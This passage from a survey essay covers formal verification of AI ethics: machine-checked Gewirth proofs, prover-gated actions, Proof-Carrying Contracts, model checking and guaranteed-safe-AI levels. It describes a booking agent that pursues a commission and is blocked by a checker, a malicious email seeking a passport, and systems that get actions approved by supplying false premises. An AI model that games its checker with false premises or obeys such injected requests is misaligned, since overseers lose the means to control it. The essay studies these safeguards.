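Benzmüller and colleagues remark that Kaplan's contexts cover agency, and they suggest trying a STIT logic, which can express who sees to what. A context determines who "I" refers to but not who is bound by an obligation, because the function that picks out obligations takes only sets of worlds as input. Any two speakers in the same world therefore have the same obligations about Ruth's well-being.

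The operator also doesn't specify who must act. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller see this as faithful to Gewirth, who distinguishes a demand that concerns others in general from a duty that falls on a particular person. But a limit on an AI system has to be a duty of that system. "It ought to be the case that nobody interferes with Ruth" does not determine whether a robot that sees Carl locking her in should stop him, call someone or carry on with its deliveries.

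### Interference without anyone interfering

According to the interference axiom, if something is impossible, somebody is interfering with it. If Carl falls ill and nothing can restore his health, then somebody is interfering with his well-being. The axiom applies to every state of affairs, so it also implies that somebody is preventing Ruth from squaring the circle. The converse holds too, so interfering with something requires making it impossible. A thief who takes Carl's savings therefore does not interfere with his well-being as long as Carl could still regain that well-being.

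With this axiom, a right to well-being is equivalent to an obligation that well-being remain possible, regardless of whether illness, a flood or a murderer threatens it. The formal theory therefore cannot express the dispute between Pilon and other followers of Gewirth about rights to help.

The weaker version, on which the tools failed, restricts the axiom to the speaker's own world. It has a counterexample with only two worlds. In the actual world, Carl is well. In the other, he is incurably ill, but nobody is interfering with him. "Nobody interferes with Carl" is then true in both worlds. Since neither world violates it, it is not an obligation in Carmo and Jones's sense, and Carl has no right.

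The counterexample also suggests a better axiom. The proof needs to assume only that successful interference puts well-being out of reach and that somebody could interfere. Both assumptions are far more plausible than the claim that every misfortune is caused by someone.

### One individual, two agents

Nitpick found a model with one context, one individual and two worlds, which shows that the axioms are consistent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller ran the last of their consistency checks after adding two example speakers, X and Y, where Y acknowledges X's right. Because the model has only one context, X and Y are the same person in it.

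A small model is enough to show that axioms are consistent, but it can't show how they apply to a conflict, and moral principles are mostly for dealing with conflicts. In this model, when the individual can't attain well-being, only that individual could be to blame. There is also nothing to choose, because each of the model's two worlds allows only one outcome. This follows because the original axioms make both well-being and its loss obligatory, and the ability axiom then requires each to be impossible in some world.

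A worse problem arises when two agents conflict, and it affects the repaired axioms too. Suppose Ruth and Carl are both dying and there is only one dose of medicine. Ruth could get it, Carl could get it, or it could go to waste. The theorem implies that each of them ought to have their well-being.

- Leave aside the case where the medicine goes to waste. Ruth ought to live, and this obligation carries over to the two cases that remain.
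- Now bring the third case back. Carmo and Jones's condition for wider contexts makes it obligatory that either Ruth lives or the medicine goes to waste.
- By the same reasoning, it is obligatory that either Carl lives or the medicine goes to waste.
- There is one way to fulfil both obligations, so the logic combines them. The medicine ought to go to waste.

So the theory implies that both agents ought to die, only because they cannot both live. The axioms remain consistent, and a model finder would again find no problem.

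The proof also inherits a problem from its logic, in which violating one obligation can make unrelated things obligatory. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic* describes the logic as immune to contrary-to-duty paradoxes, but Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, calls this consequence "patently absurd". Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, generalises the result and checks it in Lean. The generalised result needs only four of the five conditions on obligation that the Gewirth proof adopts. Under those conditions, given that somebody has interfered with Ruth, everything else that is still possible is obligatory, including interference with Carl.

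Switching to Carmo and Jones's revised logic of 2022 would not fully solve this. Kjos-Hanssen uses it to derive that a student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C, even if a B is available. In an earlier paper, he proposes separating two senses of "obligatory" that the conditions mix up: whatever the best outcomes have in common, and exactly the best outcomes. Nobody seems to have rebuilt the Gewirth proof on either.

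### How close this comes to Kornai's wish

Kornai hoped that the PGC would follow from logic alone. But the formal proof also needs nine axioms, in addition to the conditions that define obligation. An AGI could reject one of these axioms without giving up any mathematics.

The goodness axiom is the obvious one to reject. A model in which nothing is obligatory satisfies every axiom of the Gewirth proof except this one. Kjos-Hanssen lists it among the possible models of Carmo and Jones's 1997 conditions, and it satisfies their later ones too. Agents in this model act on purposes, value their freedom and well-being, and need both for everything they do, but nobody has any rights. This is the position of the amoralist who stops at step 4 of Gewirth's argument, and it is consistent unless the goodness axiom is true.

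Fuenmayor and Benzmüller answer this objection by treating the axioms as meaning postulates, which fix what words such as "good", "ought" and "interfere" mean. On this view, someone who rejects the goodness axiom is using "good" or "ought" in another sense, not exposing a gap in the argument. That may be a fair account of what Gewirth meant, but it doesn't help Kornai much, because an AGI can use words in another sense without contradicting itself, and Golding's amoralist already avoided the vocabulary of rights.

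Published reactions to the proof have been more favourable than this. Kornai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had accomplished the formalisation Kornai called for, but that much remained to be done. Benzmüller and colleagues present the work as evidence that computers can handle ambitious ethical theories without trivialising them, and describe the problems it uncovered in Gewirth's argument as minor. They are largely right about what computers can handle, since the proof follows Gewirth's steps in readable formulas. It is hard to accept that the problems are minor, because one of the premises the formalisation uncovered is the step from value to obligation, which is the central point in the dispute over the argument.

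The machine-checked version has made the dispute over Gewirth's argument much more precise. Critics once had to argue about whether a paragraph of prose contained a hidden assumption, but they can now name the axiom they dispute, remove it and see what still follows.

### Automated Kantian ethics

Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) uses the same logic and proof assistant for a different moral theory. Kant's Formula of Universal Law allows people to act only on principles that everyone could act on without contradiction. Singh adds this formula to the logic as an axiom instead of trying to prove it, then uses Isabelle to work out what follows. She argues only that Kant's moral theory is the most natural one to automate, not that it is the best.

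Singh's project is more modest and has better quality control. She writes down properties that a Kantian theory should have and uses Isabelle to look for a proof or a counterexample for each. By this measure, her version does better than two earlier attempts to formalise Kant. In a similar test, a prover could have shown that the Gewirth axioms imply that somebody ought to interfere with Carl. Singh's system still inherits the logic's behaviour after a violation. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) works with the same formula in its own logic, called FULL.

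### Which guarantee the proof gives

The proof provides the weakest of the four guarantees, that a norm follows from stated premises. With the original goodness axiom, the opposite norm also follows, so the guarantee means very little. The repaired axiom makes the guarantee meaningful, but only for those who accept the premises, and only until two agents' needs conflict or somebody breaks the rule.

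The machine-checked argument can't yet be used to check single actions, because FWB, its symbol for freedom and well-being, is undefined. Checking an action would require a description of what freedom and well-being consist of and how that action affects them. Benzmüller and colleagues suggested giving the theory to simulated agents and studying how they behave, which would belong to LogiKEy's third layer, but this was only a plan.

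Kornai wants a theorem of the form "for every x, if x is a rational agent, then x complies". The strong theorem has a similar form, but it concludes that x has a right, not that x respects anyone else's rights. The formal language has no term for accepting an obligation or acting on one, and no axiom connects what agents ought to do with the purposes they act on. The axioms are consistent with an agent whose purpose is to deprive everyone else of their well-being.

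## Checking each action against a formal code

One way to apply a formal code is to let a system act only when a prover has shown that the action is permitted, as in LogiKEy's ethical reasoner. The prover takes the system's proposed action, the relevant facts and the code. The system carries out the action if the prover derives that it is permitted, and must propose something else if the prover derives that it is forbidden.

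The prover may run out of time before it shows whether an action is permitted or forbidden, so the designers have to decide beforehand what the system should do in that case. They could let it take any action the prover has not shown to be forbidden, but then it may act whenever a question is too hard for the prover. Allowing only actions the prover has shown to be permitted would make the system stop in those cases. This is safer as long as stopping is safe, which it may not be for a robot carrying urgent medicine.

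### A planner that avoids side effects

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, considered asking an agent to prove that each action is harmless, and rejected the idea because such proofs take too much computation in a general logic. They wanted to stop programs from doing damage while obeying orders. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. Their solution was to give the planner two kinds of condition that are cheap to check:

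- *dont-disturb(C)*: if C was true when the agent received its order, no action may make C false.
- *restore(C)*: if C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

The first kind overrides orders, and orders override the second kind. So the program must refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to do it is to delete files that have no backup. But it may leave a file uncompressed if it cannot carry out the order any other way.

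In the disk example, the *dont-disturb* condition is that every file is either on tape or still on the disk. When the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, it compares each effect of the deletion with each condition and finds that this one becomes false unless the file is on tape. It then has four options. It can *disavow* the effect if it was already there at the start, or *confront* an effect that occurs only in certain circumstances by preventing those circumstances. It can *evade* the problem by making the other half of the condition true, or *refuse* the action and look for another. Here the file exists and deletion always removes it, so the planner must copy it to tape first or leave it alone.

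Each comparison is fast, but the conditions can make the search for a plan much longer. The conditions never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. This depends on measuring every change from the moment of the order. Files created after that moment have no protection, so the program may delete a new chapter that you save while it is clearing the disk. Weld and Etzioni exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change, knows all the relevant facts and can predict every effect of its actions. They call weakening these assumptions the most important open problem.

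### Two hospital robots and four codes

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, returned to the more general design. Their robots perform only actions that a prover can show are permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. The premises include the code, general truths about time and events, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and his colleagues expected at most four million formulas. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults human overseers.

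Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots. R1 looks after a patient on life support who should recover, and R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. R2 could delay the drug to save money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | R1 and the life support | R2 and the drug | Result if both robots obey |
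|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must switch it off | No rule | The first patient dies |
| J* | Must switch it off | Must delay it | The worst outcome |
| O | No rule | Must not delay it | The first patient may live or die |
| O* | Must not switch it off | Must not delay it | The best outcome |

A further premise is that if R1 leaves the life support on and R2 doesn't delay the drug, the best outcome follows, written (+!!). The overseers then check whether each code implies (+!!). Only O* does, which adds the missing rule for R1 to O. Code O has a counterexample in which both robots comply and R2 delivers the drug on time, but R1 switches off the life support.

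Proving that the robots *ought* to do these things does not prove that they will. To conclude that they will, Bringsjord and colleagues add the premise that robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, and they treat the obligations in the codes as stringent. Because the proof assumes that the robots obey the codes, it is a good test of the codes but not of whether the robots will obey them.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, translated the example into standard deontic logic and gave it to the prover Hyper. To test O*, they added the formula ◇¬(+!!), which means that something other than the best outcome is permitted. Hyper found a contradiction for O* but not for the other three codes. They conclude that the best outcome will come about under O*, but Hyper proved only that (+!!) is true in every ideal world, which means that the best outcome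 *ought* to come about. The translation leaves out the premise that the robots obey their code, so the proof doesn't show what they will do.

Furbach and colleagues report that Hyper took 0.048 seconds for the reasoning and 2.596 seconds including the translation of the formulas. Another reasoner, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds. Two and a half seconds is fast enough for people choosing a code in advance, but slow for a robot that has to check every movement. Since the code doesn't change from one action to the next, engineers could probably do most of the translation beforehand.

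The test is meaningful only if the code is consistent. If the hospital adopted both J* and O* by mistake, Hyper would prove that both the best and the worst outcomes are guaranteed. Engineers should therefore first run Hyper on the code alone to check it for consistency, a use that Furbach and colleagues also propose.

Bringsjord and colleagues require robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all obligatory ones. They point out that these requirements do not cover what a robot should do after a person or another robot has broken a rule, and they use Chisholm's paradox to show that standard deontic logic cannot handle such cases.

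### The doctrine of double effect

Codes like O* contain simple prohibitions, but many moral rules also depend on why someone acts. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises a well-known one, under which an action that does both good and harm can be permissible if the good clearly outweighs the harm and the harm is only a side effect.

They use the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that describes how events start and end "fluents", facts that hold for a time, such as "the door is open". It has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires or intends at a given time. Its obligation operator also takes an agent, a time and a situation, so it can express whose duty something is, which the machine-checked version of Gewirth's argument cannot. The calculus defines its operators through rules of inference instead of possible worlds.

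Such a logic needs a special prover. Suppose a nurse knows that the patient in bed 4 is asleep, and the patient in bed 4 happens to be the mayor. A prover that swaps one description for the other will conclude that the nurse knows the mayor is asleep, which may be false. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's ShadowProver replaces each statement about knowledge or intention with a plain symbol before it calls an ordinary first-order prover, so that the ordinary prover can't make the swap. It alternates between these calls and applying the special rules for knowledge, intention and so on.

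In the formulas below, Γ is everything the reasoner has been given, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". An agent a may take action α at time t in situation σ if it meets four conditions:

1. *The action is not forbidden.* Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
2. *It does enough good overall.* Add up the value of the fluents that the action starts, subtract the value of those it ends, and do this for every moment up to a time limit. Γ must prove that the total is above a threshold γ.
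3. *The agent means well.* Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and does not prove that it intends any bad one.
4. *The harm is not a means to the good.* Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(bad, t₁), Holds(good, t₂)), where ▷ stands for "is a means to".

They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but they leave it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do if things were different.

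To test the fourth condition, we delete every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect then fails to occur, the harm was a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their formulas on trolley problems that psychologists had used to study people's moral judgements. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. If we delete the one person, diverting the trolley still saves the five, so the death is a side effect. In another case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. If we delete him, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means and the doctrine forbids the push.

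In a third case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. Under the test, his death counts as a means, although most philosophers would allow the diversion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore also consider the doctrine of triple effect, which permits harm as a means provided the agent doesn't intend it.

They admit that the test for means is imperfect when the two effects involve the same object. In their example, someone hits a window with a bat, and the test deletes the window along with the bat. This problem is more serious than they suggest, because it also arises in a standard example of double effect, in which a doctor gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life. Both effects involve the patient, so deleting the patient also removes the pain relief. The test therefore counts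 the early death as a means to the relief and forbids the morphine.

The first and third conditions also require something *not* to follow, which no program can always establish in first-order logic. A program that stops searching after a minute has to treat "no proof found" as "no proof exists", so an action is more likely to pass when the proof that it is forbidden is harder to find. Missing information also makes actions more likely to pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding their conditions as a layer on top of any AI system, including a neural network, that exposes a few parameters. But somebody then has to write formulas about what the network intends, and the check will miss any bad intention that nobody has written down.

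Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the calculus has also been used to model weakness of will and virtue ethics. They sketch an algorithm for automating part of the proof search.

### Supervisors for agents that learn

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns which moves tend to bring rewards, and it has no written plan to inspect. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues added a supervisor that checks such an agent's moves against norms while it plays the arcade game Pac-Man. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which has efficient provers, unlike most deontic logics.

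Pac-Man is a useful test because good play and good behaviour conflict. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts frightened, and Pac-Man earns 200 extra points for eating a frightened ghost. Following a norm against eating ghosts therefore means giving up points, and an agent that only maximises its score will break it.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the more abstract norm that Pac-Man must be benevolent. To apply it, the supervisor needs further rules, such as that eating a person is not benevolent, and a specification of what counts as eating a ghost. The agents use a simpler learning method that can't handle the full game, so they play a miniature version with one ghost.

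*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) replaces the supervisor's logic with answer set programming, in which a solver looks for combinations of statements that obey a list of rules. Each norm has a penalty and a priority level, and the solver first minimises the penalties at the highest level. For example, if the duty to bring a medicine to Ward 3 has a higher priority level than the duty to stay out, the solver sends the hospital's robot in.

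Several minor norms can also add up to outweigh a more serious norm on the same level. If one duty has a penalty of 3 and three others have a penalty of 1 each, breaking the first is as bad as breaking the other three. If there were a fourth duty with a penalty of 1, breaking all four would be worse than breaking the first. Engineers who want a limit that no number of minor duties can override must therefore give it a level of its own.

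A practical advantage of this method is that the solver can still recommend an action when every option breaks a norm. However, its rules exclude any answer in which the agent leaves a listed obligation unfulfilled, so an obligation that loses a conflict disappears from the answer and only the penalty remains. An audit would therefore need to check the penalties as well as the listed obligations. Hatschka and colleagues report that, in the Pac-Man tests, the method performed comparably to earlier supervisors and produced ethically preferable results. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues the work on such supervisors and presents a complete normative pipeline for learning agents.

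### Lean4Agent

Agents built on large language models act mostly by calling tools, such as programs that send emails or make payments. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify the workflows that such agents follow. A workflow is a list of steps with written instructions, possibly with branches and loops. A language model annotates each step with what must be true before it and what should be true after it. Lean then checks that the earlier steps supply everything each later step needs.

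For example, one workflow for fixing software had a step that was supposed to verify a repair using evidence from the previous step. But each step ran without access to the earlier conversation, so the evidence never reached it. Lean4Agent found this error before anyone ran the workflow.

The proof assumes that the language model *can* do each step correctly if the step starts with what it needs. Lean proves only that the plan is coherent under this assumption, not that the model will do the steps correctly or that any of them is permitted. A coherent plan for stealing medicines from the pharmacy would therefore pass.

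Wang and colleagues compared workflows that passed the check with workflows that failed it, using five language models. On 50 hard software problems, the models solved 58.27% with passing workflows and 43.47% with failing ones, a difference of 14.80 percentage points. On 100 questions about AI papers, the difference was 9.07 points. These differences are substantial, but they come from only three passing and three failing workflows for each kind of task. The passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops, so they may have done better partly because they were better written in general.

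The annotations were fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked all 1,460 and found 36 errors, and correcting these did not change whether any workflow passed. When a workflow passed but the agent still failed a task, Wang and colleagues also used the annotations to find the faulty step and rewrite it. On 20 paper questions that the agents had first got wrong, this method's success rate was about 7 percentage points higher (between one and two more questions) than that of rewriting without the formal check.

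### A proof with every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) comes much closer to the original design. The agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has no other way to reach the outside world. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it.

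In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so the agent tries to book it. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement the agent has to prove is false, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later, a malicious email asks for the passport, and the Airlock rejects the call to send it. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the email's deception, because neither can produce a valid proof.

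The Airlock writes the statement to be proved itself. Let C(s) mean that state s complies with the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting from s, could lead to s′. If the agent sees v, it must prove, for every state s of an active contract:

(View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → (∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

In words, every possible result of the call must comply with the contract, regardless of the state of anything the agent cannot see. The ∃ clause requires the model to allow at least one result. Without it, "every result complies" would be trivially true for a call that the model doesn't cover, because that call would have no possible results.

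From this, Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the contract holds at every instant from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests and even if it is hostile. They checked their results in Lean. Checking each call therefore guarantees that the whole run satisfies the contract, provided that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock's software runs as specified, and D covers everything the tools and the outside world might do during a call. Concluding that the family is actually safe also requires assuming that the recorded states match the world and that the contract captures what the family wanted.

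Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how well this works in practice. Their proposed evaluation would record how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire and how many tasks the agents complete. Counting completed tasks is essential because a system could avoid breaking any contract by rejecting every call. They also distinguish their system from others with similar names. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, for example, uses "proof" for records such as approval receipts, which help with accountability but don't prove anything about what an action will do.

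### When the proof comes too late

A robot acting in real time can't wait long for a proof. Weld and Etzioni deal with this by restricting what the conditions can express, while Bringsjord and colleagues suspend the robot. Suspending a robot is reasonable when it is about to switch off life support, but dangerous when it is adjusting a ventilator.

Ciliberto and colleagues handle this better by having the Airlock run a control routine while the agent looks for a proof. The routine waits, corrects the situation or ends the contract. Before the contract starts, somebody must prove that the routine can keep to the contract from every state that complies with it. For the hospital's robot, this requirement would expose a badly written limit. "The robot is outside Ward 3" is true even of a robot moving too fast to stop before the door, so the proof fails. The engineers have to change the limit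 to something like "the robot is outside Ward 3 and has room to stop". This also solves the problem of an action that is harmless in itself but leaves the robot unable to comply a moment later.

The world may also change while the agent works on its proof, so the agent can prove that its call will still be safe after up to n runs of the control routine. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof must then cover everything that could happen in that time. This is manageable for a hotel booking. In a corridor full of visitors, however, any n large enough for the agent to find a proof may be too large for the call to remain provably safe.

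### Harm by doing nothing

A checker that only blocks actions can't make a system act. Under code O*, R1 must not switch off the life support, but if it fails by itself, R1 can let the patient die without breaking any rule. An idle agent likewise satisfies every *dont-disturb* condition.

One remedy is to add duties to help, as Asimov did when his First Law of Robotics forbade robots to let people come to harm "through inaction". Weld and Etzioni doubted that this would work well, because an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. More modest duties, such as "the patient in bed 4 gets her medicine by noon", avoid this problem, but a checker can enforce them only if it treats waiting as an action that needs approval.

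*Proof-Carrying Contracts* does treat waiting this way. If waiting at 11:55 could break the contract, the control routine must do something else. By default, however, the routine ends the contract, and in the standard template the clauses apply only while a contract is active. This is fair to a family whose trip falls through, because they get their deposit back, but it doesn't help a patient who needs medicine. To guarantee the delivery, the hospital would need a control routine that can bring the medicine without the agent, and the hospital may then not need the agent for this task.

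### Who supplies the facts

If the robot reports that Ward 3 is empty, the prover will correctly conclude that the robot may enter. A system that can choose the premises can get almost any action approved, whether it lies or is mistaken. The doctrine of double effect is especially vulnerable because two of its conditions depend on what the system intends and how much it values each effect. Lean4Agent has a milder form of the problem, since it uses a language model to judge results that Lean and ordinary programs can't check.

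The Airlock avoids the most direct form of the problem by reading the state itself, so the agent can't add a false premise. But if a language model produces the hotel ratings, a hotel could write its description to impress that model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing such models on misleading examples, fixing in advance what evidence they see, and limiting repeated requests. The Airlock checks every tool call, but secrets can also leak without one. If the agent runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees.

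Independent facts are easiest to get when someone else already keeps the records, as with bank balances, bookings and files. A robot learns much of what it needs to know from its own cameras, and the neural network that interprets the images may be the same one that chooses the actions. The hospital can install a separate sensor to detect whether the door to Ward 3 is open, but a sensor that detects whether the person lying in the corridor needs help is much harder to build.

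## Proving that a whole system stays within limits

When actions are checked one at a time, most of the proving happens while the system is running. Engineers can also prove in advance that no possible run breaks a limit. If the system has few enough states, a computer can do this by examining all of them, which is called model checking.

### Searching every state

Suppose the hospital's robot is standing still, 3 metres from the door of Ward 3. Each second it chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2 metres a second, at most 1 faster or slower than its previous speed, and keeps to it for that second. Its software rejects any move that would take it through the door. Let (d, v) mean that the robot is d metres from the door and has just moved at speed v. A model checker starts from (3, 0), lists every state the robot can reach in one move, then every state it can reach from those, and continues until it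 finds no new ones.

It finds eight states, including one from which the robot cannot avoid entering the ward. The robot gets there by speeding up to 1, which takes it to (2, 1), and then to 2, which takes it to (0, 2). The software allows both moves because the robot is still outside the ward. But the robot can slow down only to 1 metre a second, so its next move takes it through the door whichever moves the software rejects. The model checker reports this sequence of moves as a counterexample.

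The engineers can add a rule that the robot may move at 2 metres a second only if the move leaves it at least 1 metre from the door. With this rule, the model checker finds seven states. The robot is outside the ward in all of them and always has a permitted move, so it stays outside in every run, however long.

This is a proof about a model, and the robot's program may differ from the model. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that *program* model checkers avoid this problem by following every path through the actual program. This is usually much slower than checking a model, but it happens before the robot goes into service. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends one such tool, AJPF, partly because it doesn't slow the robot down in operation.

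### An aircraft that ranks its principles

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to an agent that makes ethical choices for an uncrewed aircraft. It is a BDI agent, meaning its program contains explicit beliefs, desires (long-term aims) and intentions (the aims it is currently pursuing). In normal flight it uses plans its programmers wrote in advance. If none of these applies or the current one fails, it gets alternatives from a separate planner. The planner labels each alternative with the ethical principles it might violate, and the agent chooses the least bad one according to a fixed ranking.

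Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner from 2013, give an example in which the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. Higher numbers mark worse violations:

| Plan | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
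| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent first compares the worst violation of each plan, which rules out the field with people. The other two plans tie at 4, so it compares their next-worst violations and chooses the road. It considers only whether a plan might violate a principle, not how severe or likely the violation would be. A tiny risk to one person therefore counts for more than the certain loss of a power line.

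They verified the agent in a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps coming after the agent has turned right, as the rules require. The planner offers three alternatives. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (φ₁, rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4). An emergency landing risks that too, and also breaks the low-flying rule (φ₂, rank 2) and might hit something on the ground (φ₃, rank 3). They proved one formula for each principle. The formula for φ₃ is:

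□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

Here □ means "at every moment from now on" and B means "the agent believes". So whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ₃, it believes that every untried alternative violates φ₃ or φ₄. AJPF let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point and each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per formula.

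The four formulas do not quite prove that the agent makes the best choice. After turning left has failed, an agent that made an emergency landing instead of returning to base would still satisfy all four, because both plans violate φ₄ and the formulas do not cover the landing's additional violations. Dennis and colleagues mention that more formulas of the same kind can prove that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

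Model checking can also test whether the ranking gives sensible results. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes another landing example, in which the aircraft has up to four options, including an empty field where landing violates nothing. Dennis and Fisher checked the agent's choice for every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that it lands on a road only if the empty field is unavailable.

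Such a test exposed a fault in a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. During a fire at night, the home should turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Its designers had given "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. People need light to find their way out, so the home would not evacuate anyone. The designers now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on. Dennis and Fisher doubt that people who approved the home's values would have noticed the problem.

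### What the agent believes

The 2016 result is that the agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The theorem still holds if the planner overlooks a family having a picnic in the supposedly empty field and the agent therefore lands there.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) deliberately replace the claim □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". Checking the second claim requires no model of the outside world, because the model checker can feed the agent every combination of inputs, including false ones, and check what the agent decides. Engineers can then derive further conclusions by adding explicit assumptions about the world.

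This division of labour makes sense for an aircraft whose sensors and controls other engineers have already tested, but it relies heavily on whatever produces the beliefs. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed early ethical robots and found that the case studies either used very simple methods to interpret a situation or supplied the interpretation in advance. In the 2013 aircraft scenarios, the researchers wrote the planner's answers themselves.

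Later work mostly extends the range of rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes two examples. Ghosh and Smith apply model checking to a drone in changing surroundings, with actions classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Priya and Rao apply a deontic temporal logic to systems that predict reoffending and loan repayment.

### Guaranteed safe AI

To prove something about how an AI system affects people, engineers need a model of the world as well as of the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme with three components: a world model, a specification and a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model. The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can provide that proof or bound.

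In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, a specification takes the system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies within a permitted range. They think society should ideally choose the range by collective deliberation.

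They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
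| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound simplification of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Written by AI from parts that people have audited | The same, but also using the system's internal states |
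| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a bound on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

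Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 is close to Kornai's demand for short proofs, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because a small program can check them. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier that uses a black-box simulator proves something only about the simulator.

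The world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of one. This distinguishes uncertainty with known odds from uncertainty without them (Knightian uncertainty). The hospital may know how often the robot's brakes fail but not how likely a visitor is to step in front of it. The model can then include every way the visitor might behave, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the robot takes one step a second. The guaranteed probability of safety is still 99% after 10,000 steps, or just under three hours, but falls to 37% after a million steps, or less than twelve days. The robot may well be safer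 than this bound, since an error in the model need not cause an accident.

They therefore suggest guaranteeing safety for a limited period and then verifying the system again. A monitor can also compare what happens with the model's predictions, and hand control to a simpler verified backup if the two differ.

### A limit on added harm

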